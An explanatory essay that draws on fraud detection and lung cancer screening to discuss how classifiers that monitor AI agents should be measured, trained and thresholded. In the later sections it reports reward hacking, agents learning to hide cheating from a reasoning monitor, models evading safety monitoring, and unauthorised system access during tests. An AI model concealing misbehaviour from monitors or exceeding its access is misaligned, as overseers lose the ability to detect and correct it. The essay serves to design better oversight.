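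Fraud teams therefore rank each day's payments by the classifier's score and judge it by the share of the top $k$ that are fraudulent, called the precision in the top $k$ or alert precision. The order of payments below the top $k$ does not affect the day's work. As in security centres, too many false alerts may also lead investigators to ignore other alerts.

The researchers also measure precision by card, because a thief often uses a card several times and an investigator deals with the whole card in one call. Suppose an investigator gets alerts for ten payments, seven on one stolen card and three on three cards that their owners still have. Seven of the ten alerts are correct, so the alert precision is 70%. But the investigator makes four calls and finds one stolen card, so the card precision is 25%. An agent that tries the same forbidden action seven times in one run would inflate a monitor's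 alert precision in the same way.

On days when fewer cards are fraudulent than investigators can check, even a perfect list contains false alarms. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones. Card precision is 40%, which is 80% of the 50% that a perfect list would have achieved. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this ratio the normalised card precision, and on such days it equals sensitivity. A team can track its card precision daily, but it doesn't know how many fraudulent cards it missed until the late complaints come in.

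A team that counts cards rather than payments also needs to combine each card's payment scores into one. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods on 12 million payments from the payment company Worldline. Taking the card's highest score was the most reliable. A weighted average did clearly worse because harmless payments dilute it. In the paper's example, a card with two payments scoring 0.88 and 0.87 has a weighted average of 0.88, which drops to 0.74 after one more payment scoring 0.20. Averaging over an AI agent's run would be even riskier, because hundreds of harmless steps may surround a single dangerous one.

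### Learning from the classifier's own alerts

The investigators' verdicts are the only recent labels, and they come from a biased sample of payments that the classifier already found suspicious and other payments on the same cards. If thieves discover a type of purchase that gets low scores, those payments don't reach an investigator, so the next night's training data contains no verdicts on them and the classifier keeps missing them. Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, point out that the team may have to wait up to a week for cardholders to notice the fraud. Alert precision can stay high throughout, because it covers only the payments on the investigators' list.

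The late labels, by contrast, cover all payments, but they reflect how shoppers and thieves behaved a week or a month ago.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the verdicts and another on the late labels, and averaged the two probabilities. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Pooling the two kinds of label to train a single model would make the verdicts a very small part of the training data. In the main experiment, eight days of late labels covered about 1.5 million payments in the larger dataset, while 15 days of verdicts covered the recent payments on 1,500 cards. The table gives the results for 2014–15 with a verification delay of seven days.

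| Training data | Alert precision | Card precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and late labels, separate models | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All payments of the past week, if labels came at once | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

Separate models found 12 more stolen cards than pooling did for the same 100 calls. In the 2013 data, card precision rose from 22% to 35%.

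In another of their experiments, eight models each learned from one day of late labels, and a ninth learned from the verdicts. When the nine were combined with equal weights, card precision in 2014–15 was 26%. Giving the verdict model half of the total weight raised it to 39%.

The third row of the table shows an ideal that no bank could achieve, because it assumes that investigators immediately know the truth about every payment. The ideal model still produced a worse list than the model trained only on verdicts, probably because picking the top of the list requires telling frauds from legitimate payments that look like frauds, and the verdicts consist largely of such cases. The ideal model had the highest AUROC because it was better at ranking payments in general. A team that chose its classifier by AUROC would have ranked the verdict model last, although it came second on precision.

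The bias in the verdicts is therefore partly useful, and a standard method for removing it made the results worse. Importance weighting weights each labelled case in inverse proportion to its chance of being selected, so that types of case that are rarely labelled count for more. With these weights, the verdict model's alert precision fell from 73% to 68% in 2014–15 and from 73% to 59% in 2013. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this happened because the payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the weights reduce the influence of the frauds. The weighted model also used a different type of random forest, which may account for some of the drop. When the researchers instead drew the labelled cases at random from payments above €500, the method worked as intended.

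Recent verdicts also help a classifier keep up with change. In a version of the experiment with a 15-day delay, a model that learned only from late labels reached a card precision of 24% in 2014–15, even though it was retrained every day. A model that was never updated reached 23%. The combined system, which now had 30 days of verdicts to learn from, reached 38%.

The bias can still do harm. Cardholders' complaints eventually provide labels for some of the frauds that the classifier missed. Without those complaints, the team would have only the verdicts from its own investigations, and a type of fraud that the classifier never flagged could stay out of the training data indefinitely.

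### Checking uncertain or random payments

A team can try to counter the bias through exploration, which means using part of its alert budget to check payments outside the top of the list. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check takes the place of a check on a riskier payment. Two other groups tested exploration and got different results.

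Soemers and colleagues treat the choice of payments as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the classic version, a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In the fraud version, a decision tree sorts payments into groups, and each group acts as one machine. The reward for checking a payment is its amount if it is fraudulent and nothing otherwise.

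The system keeps a set of models, for example 100, and uses each new verdict to update a random half of them. For every check, it picks one model at random and investigates a payment from the group that this model rates highest. The models' ratings largely match for groups with many verdicts, so the choice of model hardly matters there, but they differ for groups with few verdicts, so some checks go to groups that most of the models would not have rated highest.

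The researchers tested this on a public dataset of 284,807 real payments from two days, 492 of them fraudulent, with one check every 800 seconds. Of the payments checked by the best version, 72% were fraudulent, compared with 46% for a random forest and 38% for XGBoost, another method that uses decision trees. In simulations where new fraudsters replaced those who were caught while the others carried on, 38% of the payments checked by the same version were fraudulent, compared with 5% for the random forest and 8% for XGBoost.

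These gains are large, but exploration may not be the main cause. The comparison models apparently stayed fixed during the test, while the bandit system learned from every verdict as it came in. A fair test of exploration would compare the bandit system with one that learned just as quickly but always checked the highest-scoring payment.

Carcillo and colleagues compared strategies for choosing which card payments to check over 60 days. All the strategies started from the same data, allowed 100 checks a day and were updated daily. The baseline always checked the 100 payments with the highest scores. The exploring strategies reserved five checks for payments chosen at random, payments with scores near 0.5, or payments that looked statistically unusual. None of them beat the baseline, and the strategies that reserved checks for random or unusual payments did significantly worse.

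The classifier learned little from random checks because they rarely find fraud. Five checks a day for 60 days is 300 checks, which would find 0.6 frauds on average at a prevalence of 0.2%. Dangerous agent actions are presumably much rarer than card fraud, so random review is even less likely to find examples of them, though it can still help estimate how many a monitor misses.

Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine. This improved precision in the top 100 by 5.84% and card precision by 3.21%, even though about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong at 0.2% prevalence. The extra payments give the classifier examples of ordinary spending, which the verdicts on checked payments do not. Copying genuine payments already in the training data worked less well. Precision peaked when the researchers added about 2% of the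 day's payments, or 4,000.

When researchers removed some or all of the investigators' "genuine" verdicts from the training data, precision fell. A false alarm takes up an investigator's time, but it gives the classifier an example of a harmless case that looks suspicious. A team that monitors AI agents should keep its false alarms in the training data for the same reason.

Adding random unchecked runs as harmless examples should also work for agents. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, a developer who added 1,000 random runs a day would mislabel a dangerous one about once every 100 days.

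### Training on few frauds

Fraud researchers often use undersampling to stop a classifier from labelling every payment genuine. They keep all the frauds in the training data but only a random share of the genuine payments. The main drawback is that this throws away data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues limited this loss by using random forests in which each tree learned from all the frauds and a different random selection of genuine payments.

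Undersampling also inflates the scores, because frauds are far more common in the training data than in reality. Dal Pozzolo (2015), in *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a doctoral thesis, derives a correction. Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain kind of payment is fraudulent, and let $\beta$ be the share of genuine payments that remain in the training data. Out of every such payment, a fraction $p$ is fraud and $1-p$ is genuine. Undersampling keeps all of the first but only $\beta(1-p)$ of the second, so a model that fits the reduced data well will give the score

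$$s = \frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}.$$

In terms of odds, undersampling divides the odds of being genuine by $1/\beta$, and the correction restores them.

Suppose a bank has a million past payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It keeps all the frauds and 2,000 of the 998,000 genuine payments, so $\beta$, the fraction of genuine payments kept, is about 0.002.

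| Model's score | Corrected probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 67% |

A payment with a score of 0.5 is no more suspicious than average. Only about one in 56 payments with a score of 0.9 is fraudulent, even though 0.9 looks like near certainty.

Dal Pozzolo tested the correction on the two-day dataset used in the bandit study and measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). Corrected scores generally had smaller errors than raw ones, and the raw scores were worst where the undersampling was strongest. In tests on 17 other datasets, models trained on all the data were the best calibrated. The corrected scores were almost as well calibrated, and the raw scores were much worse.

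The formula assumes that the genuine payments were removed at random and that fraud is as common when the classifier is used as in the original data. If a developer keeps the harmless cases that look most suspicious, no single value of $\beta$ is right for all cases. The formula also works for duplicated positives, since including each one ten times has the same effect on the scores as keeping a tenth of the negatives. But it corrects only the proportions, so the scores will still be wrong if the extra positives are synthetic and differ from real ones, as in the test of detectors for hijacked agents described earlier.

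A common alternative is Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression to convert raw scores into probabilities. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the limitations of this method. Platt's scaling needs labelled outcomes, including enough real positives to make its estimates reliable at high scores.

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a team that only checks the 100 highest-scoring payments can ignore it. The team needs the correction if it also wants to take money into account.

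### Thresholds that vary with the amount

If missing a fraudulent payment costs the bank its amount $A$, the cost rule given earlier sets the threshold at

$$\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+A}.$$

Suppose a false alarm costs €10 in staff time and customer annoyance. The bank should then question a €40 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 20%, but a €990 payment if it is at least 1%.

A team with a fixed number of checks can instead rank payments by expected loss, the probability of fraud times the amount. Soemers and colleagues ranked payments this way for the models they compared with their bandit system. The ranking can be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, the undersampled model above might give a €100 payment a score of 0.99 and a €500 payment a score of 0.9. If the team treats these scores as probabilities, the expected losses are €99 and €450, so the larger payment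 comes first. With corrected probabilities, the expected losses are about €17 and €9, which reverses the order.

Ranking by expected loss can also fill the list with false alarms. A €5,000 payment with a 2% probability of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so it ranks above a €90 payment with a 95% probability of fraud. Yet 49 out of 50 alerts like the one for the €5,000 payment would be false. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues similarly object that training methods that weight frauds by amount can produce many false alerts, while investigators need precise ones.

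A payment's amount is only a rough guide to the harm. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021) note in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* that a thief can reach a card's limit through several small payments, or deposit a fraudulent cheque and then withdraw cash. Stopping the first small payment can therefore prevent a loss far larger than its amount.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the payment amount is the damage an action could do. A monitor could apply a lower threshold to commands that affect a live customer database than to the same commands in a disposable test environment. Developers would have to estimate the damage themselves, since an agent's actions, unlike payments, do not come with a dollar amount.

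### Losses that a bank can absorb

A bank can decide how much fraud to tolerate. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues define the total cost of fraud as the losses from crime and false alerts plus the money spent on prevention, and say that this spending must stay below the expected gains. By that standard, a bank can sensibly let some small frauds through when stopping them would cost more than the frauds themselves. It can set the losses against its income from millions of other payments. A catastrophic action by an AI agent may have no agreed price, and the developer may be unable to compensate for it afterwards. The fact that a bank can reasonably leave many frauds undetected therefore does not justify a similar miss rate for catastrophic actions.

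Banks also rely on their customers to report most of the fraud that their systems miss. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues warn that some frauds are discovered much later or never, which makes a "genuine" label less reliable than a "fraudulent" one. But cardholders receive statements and have a financial reason to read them. The user of an AI agent may have no similar record of what the agent did, and a harmful action may hurt someone other than the user.

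This affects training as well as measurement. If a developer copied the banks and labelled every run harmless after a month without complaints, unnoticed dangerous actions would enter the training data as examples of safe behaviour. Under that rule, the unauthorised internet access in January that Anthropic found only in August would have counted as harmless for about six months.

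## How fraud moved after chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a secret key to compute a fresh code for each payment, and the key is very hard to extract. UK banks introduced chips in the mid-2000s, together with a PIN that customers type in at the till. They hoped to reduce fraud committed with counterfeit cards, lost or stolen cards, and cards intercepted in the post. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost of the change at £1–2 billion.

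Chip and PIN protected payments in shops but not payments by internet, phone or post, where the buyer supplies only the card's details. The industry calls fraud on these payments remote purchase fraud or card-not-present fraud.

### Counterfeit cards and remote purchases

The table shows losses on UK cards. The 2004 figures come from Electronic Payments International, the 2006 to 2010 figures from PYMNTS, and the later ones from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banking trade body.

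| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Chip cards quickly reduced fraud in UK shops. Losses on face-to-face payments fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to APACS, then the payment industry's trade body. Remote purchase fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (Pinsent Masons, 2005) reports that APACS was already attributing the growth in remote fraud to the chip in 2005.

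Counterfeit fraud took longer to disappear and peaked in 2008, after the chip had arrived. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain in *EMV* that forgery became easier once customers typed their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines. UK cards still had a magnetic stripe, so a counterfeit worked in any country that had not adopted chips. Fraud abroad nearly doubled in the two years to 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*. UK Finance attributes the decline since then to chips in the UK and their spread to other countries.

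### Separating displacement from growth

Remote purchase fraud would have grown even without chip cards, because people were buying more online. One way to estimate displacement is to calculate how much fraud there would have been if spending had grown but the fraud rate in each channel had stayed the same.

US data allows this calculation. American banks and shops adopted chips about a decade after British ones, and the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve study, gives fraud losses and rates for both years. Dividing the losses by the rates shows that in-person spending grew by about 3% and remote spending by about 11%. The middle column of the table applies the 2015 fraud rates to the 2016 spending.

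| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 at 2015 rates | 2016 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $3.79bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote | $3.40bn | $3.77bn | $4.57bn |
| Total | $7.08bn | $7.56bn | $7.48bn |

Growth in remote spending explains about $0.37 billion of the $1.17 billion rise in remote fraud, and a higher fraud rate explains the other $0.80 billion. In-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at the old rate. If displacement caused the whole increase in the remote rate, it cancelled about nine tenths of the in-person reduction. That estimate is probably too high, because card fraud had been growing faster than card spending since 2012 and the remote rate might have risen anyway.

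The early UK figures suggest a smaller offset. Between the first halves of 2004 and 2005, remote fraud rose by £20.4 million while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if the entire increase in remote fraud had shifted from other card fraud, it would have offset only 38% of the reduction.

UK card fraud has more than halved as a share of card spending since 2004, but the amount stolen each year is close to its 2008 level before adjusting for inflation. Losses reached a record £609.9 million in 2008, when they were 0.12% of spending, down from 0.14% in 2004. They fell to £365.4 million in 2010, rose to a new peak of £671.4 million in 2018, and were £594.9 million in 2025, or 0.057% of spending. The lower rate is not due to chips alone, because banks also improved their detection software in those years.

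The fraud rate on US debit cards from large issuers rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that counterfeit fraud on debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard did not decline as a share of in-person spending between 2015 and 2021. In 2023, in-person fraud of all kinds on these networks was $14.20 per $10,000, compared with $0.70 for cards in the European Economic Area. This may be partly because many US chip payments don't require a PIN. Gerdes and colleagues put fraud in 2015 at $3.99 per $10,000 for in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and at $12.78 for in-person payments without one.

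### Deceiving the customer

Since 2020, European law has required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The customer must give two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) reports that remote card fraud fell by 12% in 2021, after this change.

A thief can get past such a check by persuading the customer to complete it. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes a rise in this type of fraud. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The authorities call the fraud rate stable at around 0.002% of the value of payments, but the rate could have changed considerably and still rounded to the same figure. Losses on credit transfers, where the payer tells the bank to send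 money, came to €2.2 billion, and customers bore about 85% of them. More than half of the value of fraudulent transfers came from cases where the payer was manipulated, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). Losses on European cards also rose by 29% in 2024.

In UK banking, authorised push payment fraud means tricking a customer into sending money. Losses from it rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while losses on payments that the customer did not authorise fell from £784 million to £703 million. Total losses rose by 6%, much less than prices, so they fell in real terms, although the number of cases grew by a third. Comparable data on authorised fraud begins only in 2020, so it can't show how much of this fraud is card fraud that moved after chip cards were introduced.

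Fraud has moved again within this category. In 2020 more than half of the losses came from redirected payments, for example when a house buyer sends a deposit to a criminal posing as the solicitor. Banks can now warn customers when the payee's name does not match the account, and by 2025 redirection made up less than a quarter of losses. Fake investments, purchases and romances grew instead. A warning does little to stop these scams, because the victim trusts the payee and wants to pay.

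Fraud statistics can hide such a move if they leave out some kinds of fraud. Gerdes and colleagues exclude payments that the account holder authorised, so their fraud figures would fall if thieves switched from stealing card details to tricking customers into paying them. Similarly, a developer who counts only the dangerous actions that agents take through a monitored tool could mistake a shift to another tool for a drop in dangerous actions.

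The UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund many scam victims since October 2024. In the first year, banks returned 88% of the losses covered by the rules, about £173 million according to Computer Weekly. Refunds give banks a stronger reason to improve their checks, but fraudsters still gain just as much from each successful scam.

### Detection as a game

Most machine learning assumes that a detector does not affect which cases it receives. Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their model, an adversary knows the detector's rule and can alter malicious cases, but incurs a loss for each feature it changes. The adversary's best response is to find the alteration that gets a case through with the smallest loss, and to make it only if success is worth more than that loss.

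A designer who knows those costs can plan for this response. For each case that looks harmless, the designer works out which malicious cases an adversary would disguise to look like it, and raises the estimated probability of malice accordingly. In tests on spam, a filter adjusted this way did much better against such an adversary than an ordinary filter did. The adversary can then adapt to the adjusted filter, and the designer may have to adjust it again.

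*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues, models people who want a favourable decision from an institution. The institution publishes its rule, and each person then decides whether to change their own features at some cost. For example, a school might select children by the number of books in their home, because this predicts success in class. Parents could then buy books without making their children better students. The paper shows that a designer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing features have a certain simple structure. For arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation can be computationally intractable.

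Both models lead to the same condition for a detector to survive a best response. Let $G(x)$ be what an attacker gains if a malicious case $x$ gets through, and let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of changing it into $x'$. The detector still catches every malicious case it caught before if, for each of them,

$$\min_{x'\ \text{passes}} c(x,x') > G(x).$$

That is, even the cheapest successful disguise must cost more than it gains.

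Suppose a bank scores payments from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 70 or more. A fraudster gains €200 from each payment that passes and can lower its score at a cost of €10 a point, for instance by spending longer on preparation. The fraudster will then pay for a reduction of up to 20 points. In a batch with 100 frauds, 60 would score between 70 and 89 without any disguise, and 40 would score 90 or more. Among the harmless payments, 100 score 70 or more and another 400 score between 50 and 69, of which 100 are between 65 and 69. (All the numbers are invented.)

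| Situation | Threshold | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters do not react | 70 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Fraudsters react | 70 | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Bank lowers the threshold | 50 | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Each point costs €40 to fake | 65 | 100 | 200 | 33% |

At a threshold of 70, the fraudsters disguise the 60 lower-scoring payments and give up on the rest. The bank can catch all 100 again by lowering the threshold to 50, but false alarms rise fivefold. At that threshold, a fraudster has to take 21 points off a payment that would have scored 70, which costs €210, more than the fraudster can afford. If the bank finds features that cost €40 a point to fake, a fraudster can afford to remove only five points, and a threshold of 65 is low enough to catch them all.

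A detector that does not meet the condition can still reduce harm. The average loss per case of remote purchase fraud in the UK fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance credits one-time codes and other authentication checks with lowering the average loss, even though criminals often trick customers into revealing the codes.

The condition is also too weak if $x'$ includes only disguises that the same detector still checks. Chips succeeded by that standard because forging one cost more than it was worth, but thieves bought things online instead. To reduce total fraud, a bank has to count a change of channel as a disguise too, so every channel needs to be expensive to attack.

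### Ways to make evasion expensive

The best features are those an attacker cannot change without giving up the goal. A thief can easily choose a different shop or a smaller amount, but cannot produce a chip's code without the chip. An AI agent can easily change its explanation, and its reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. The effect of an action is harder to disguise. An agent that sets out to delete a database must eventually delete it, so a check on the database itself may be more robust than a check on the agent's description of its plan.

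Banks keep their blocking rules secret to make fraud harder to disguise. A fraudster who does not know the threshold has to guess how much to change. But each accepted or declined payment reveals something about the rule, so secrecy helps less as attempts accumulate. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to challenge a refusal. A detector that works only while its rules stay secret can fail suddenly, so it makes sense to test it against people who know the rules.

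Fast retraining limits how long a disguise stays useful, but late labels slow it down. Labels for scams arrive especially late. UK Finance notes that some victims of investment and romance fraud take years to realise what happened, so many of the cases that banks logged in 2025 must have begun earlier.

Layered checks each add to the attacker's work if they require separate disguises, but they add much less if one trick defeats them all. For example, a customer who believes in a fake investment will enter the correct password, type in the code and click past the warning. The UK's Banking Protocol adds a different kind of check by training branch staff to recognise customers who may be acting under a criminal's influence and to call the police. In 2025 staff made 12,034 emergency calls, which prevented losses of £58.8 million.

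AI developers have had the same weakness. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added explicit limits in the instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and a classifier that can block an action, end the task and alert a person.

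### A tumour, a fraudster and a trained agent

Tumours don't change in response to the radiologist's methods, so a screening programme's sensitivity on last year's scans should hold for this year's as long as the patients and equipment are similar. In the model, disguise is infinitely difficult in this case because a tumour can't choose to disguise itself.

Fraudsters respond to detection, but under constraints. Each attempt may use up a stolen card and usually reveals only whether the payment was accepted, and repeated failures can attract attention. But fraudsters can share what they learn, so a method one of them discovers may soon appear in many places. Sensitivity measured last month is therefore an optimistic estimate for next month.

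An agent trained with the classifier's score as a penalty is much harder to defend against than a fraudster. Training may include a very large number of attempts, each of which provides information about what the classifier flags, and failure doesn't deter the agent from trying again. The agent can learn to evade the classifier without knowing it exists or intending to deceive anyone, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever earned more reward. Keeping the classifier secret offers almost no protection, because its score is part of the reward.

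Most agents in use are not being trained against the classifier that monitors them. A deployed agent may try another approach after the classifier blocks an action, but the block does not change its parameters. If the developer later trains on those runs and rewards the ones the classifier did not flag, the deployed classifier becomes a training penalty too. Choosing between finished models by how rarely the classifier flags them also favours evasion, but far more weakly, because a developer has only a few models to choose from.

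### When a penalty teaches concealment

Simple arithmetic shows when a penalty favours honest work and when it favours evading the classifier. Let $r_h$ be the average reward for honest attempts at a task and $r_c$ the higher reward for cheating. The classifier flags honest attempts with probability $f$ and cheating attempts with probability $q$, and each flag costs a penalty $\lambda$. Honest work earns more on average if

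$$\lambda(q-f) > r_c-r_h.$$

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and success earns a reward of 1. The penalty is also 1, and the classifier flags 5% of honest attempts.

| Behaviour | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5% | 0.35 |
| Open cheating | 90% | 0.10 |
| Concealed cheating | 10% | 0.90 |

The penalty looks effective against open cheating, which earns less than honest work, but concealed cheating would earn the most if training ever produced it. The penalty would have to exceed 12 for honest work to earn more again, and at that level false alarms alone would push the average reward for honest work below zero. If concealment lowers the chance of a flag to 5%, the same as for honest work, no penalty is large enough.

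Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a language model to monitor an agent's written reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor was effective because the agent often stated that it was going to cheat. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, cheating at first declined, but with enough training the agent learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning. The monitor's flags became rarer, so a developer who watched only the flags would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

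Anthropic tries to avoid such pressure out of the same concern, but found in 2026 that configuration errors had introduced it into some training runs. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and added technical safeguards to prevent a repeat.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had also built a classifier for higher-risk training environments, similar to the one that stops agents from escaping test environments. It modified this classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. This is harder than removing the penalty for flagged attempts, because if a developer only leaves those attempts out of training, as in the milder option that Yu et al. tried, cheating that the classifier misses still earns its reward and becomes more common. A developer can reduce this effect by using flags to find and fix the tasks that allow cheating, and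 by keeping a separate monitor that is not used in training. The separate monitor can show whether misbehaviour has declined, provided it does not miss the same misbehaviour as the classifier.

Repairing a task lowers $r_c$, the reward for cheating, so less depends on the classifier. It also matters for monitoring, because rewarding cheating can make a model more inclined to evade monitors even when no monitor's score is part of the reward. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task, and it attacked simulated computer systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

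During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repairs. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so those flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

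## Setting the threshold in lung and thyroid cancer screening

Tumours do not adapt to detection, so screening researchers can change a threshold and measure the effect directly. They can also run randomised trials that count deaths as well as cancers found, to test whether screening helps people.

### A trial in which 96% of alarms were false

*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (Aberle, Adams and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of the US National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74. All had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 30 years, and any who had quit had done so within the past 15 years. Half of them, chosen at random, had a low-dose CT scan (a three-dimensional image of the lungs) once a year for three years. The other half had chest X-rays on the same schedule. Radiologists called a CT scan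 positive if it showed an uncalcified nodule (a small spot of dense tissue) at least 4 mm across, or another suspicious abnormality.

The CT scans produced 18,146 positive results, and doctors confirmed lung cancer after 649 of them. The other 96.4% were false alarms. In most of these, the nodule was real but was probably a lymph node or a small lump left by old inflammation. A security analyst would call these benign triggers.

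Precision was therefore 3.6%. About 17,500 of the 74,400 scans without cancer were positive, a false-alarm rate of 23.5%. A positive scan multiplied the odds of cancer by only four, compared with 90 for the hypothetical danger classifier above.

Screening still saved lives. Over a median follow-up of about six and a half years, 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group died of lung cancer. The lung cancer death rate was 20% lower with CT (95% confidence interval 7% to 27%).

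The large number of false alarms was tolerable because the usual response to a positive scan was another scan or a visit to a doctor. Aberle and colleagues had complete records for 17,053 of the false alarms. Only 457, or 2.7%, led to an invasive procedure such as a biopsy or an operation. Major complications followed 12 of the false alarms. Six people without lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, though nobody knows whether the procedures caused these deaths.

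The researchers estimate that CT prevented one lung cancer death for every 320 people screened, or about 83 deaths in all. For each death prevented, there were roughly 210 false alarms, five or six of which led to an invasive procedure. If every false alarm had led to surgery, the same scans could easily have done more harm than good.

Chest X-rays had a precision of 5.5%, higher than CT's, and raised far fewer alarms. But they missed 137 of 416 cancers, while CT missed 44 of 693. A hospital that chose its test by precision would have chosen X-rays, even though they did not reduce lung cancer deaths among similar smokers in another large US trial.

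### Raising the minimum nodule size

In 2014 the American College of Radiology introduced Lung-RADS, a set of rules that sorts scans into categories by the size and appearance of any nodules. Categories 3 and 4 count as positive. For a first scan, Lung-RADS raised the minimum nodule size for a positive result from 4 mm at the widest point to an average diameter of 6 mm, according to *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations*. *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied the new rules to the trial's old scans. The last three rows of the table follow from the published rates and the number of scans.

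| | Trial's rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, first scan | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| False-alarm rate, later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Sensitivity, first scan | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity, later scans | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| False alarms, all scans | about 17,500 | about 5,900 |
| Cancers flagged | 649 | 563 |
| Precision | 3.6% | 8.7% |

Lung-RADS would have avoided about 11,600 false alarms and missed 86 more cancers. According to CancerNetwork's *Lung-RADS Reduces False Positives, Sensitivity of Lung Screening*, 25 of the 86 were on first scans and 61 on later ones. That is one extra missed cancer for about every 135 false alarms avoided.

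The scans that changed from positive to negative determine whether this is a good exchange. Under the old rule, one positive scan in 28 led to a cancer diagnosis. Among the scans that only the old rule flagged, it was one in 136. By the decision rule given earlier, those scans are worth flagging only if a missed cancer is at least 135 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer considering raising a danger classifier's threshold should likewise examine the cases between the old and new thresholds, because the average precision across all flagged cases overstates their value.

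A missed cancer is not always fatal, since the next annual scan may catch it in time. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, notes that patients whose cancers Lung-RADS would have missed survived about as well as the others. This is weak evidence that the misses are harmless, because Pinsky and colleagues applied the Lung-RADS rules to old scans from a trial that had already flagged these cancers. The patients could be treated promptly, so their survival does not show what would have happened after a year's delay.

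The test may also overstate how well Lung-RADS performs, because the College used data from the same trial when it wrote the rules. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening*, a 2024 review, cites three studies in which the false-alarm rate with Lung-RADS was between 10% and 25%. In one clinical programme covered by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, sensitivity was 93.1%, the false-alarm rate was 16.2% and precision was 10.6%. The false-alarm rate was about twice as high as when Lung-RADS was applied to the trial's scans, but precision was higher because cancer was more common among the programme's patients.

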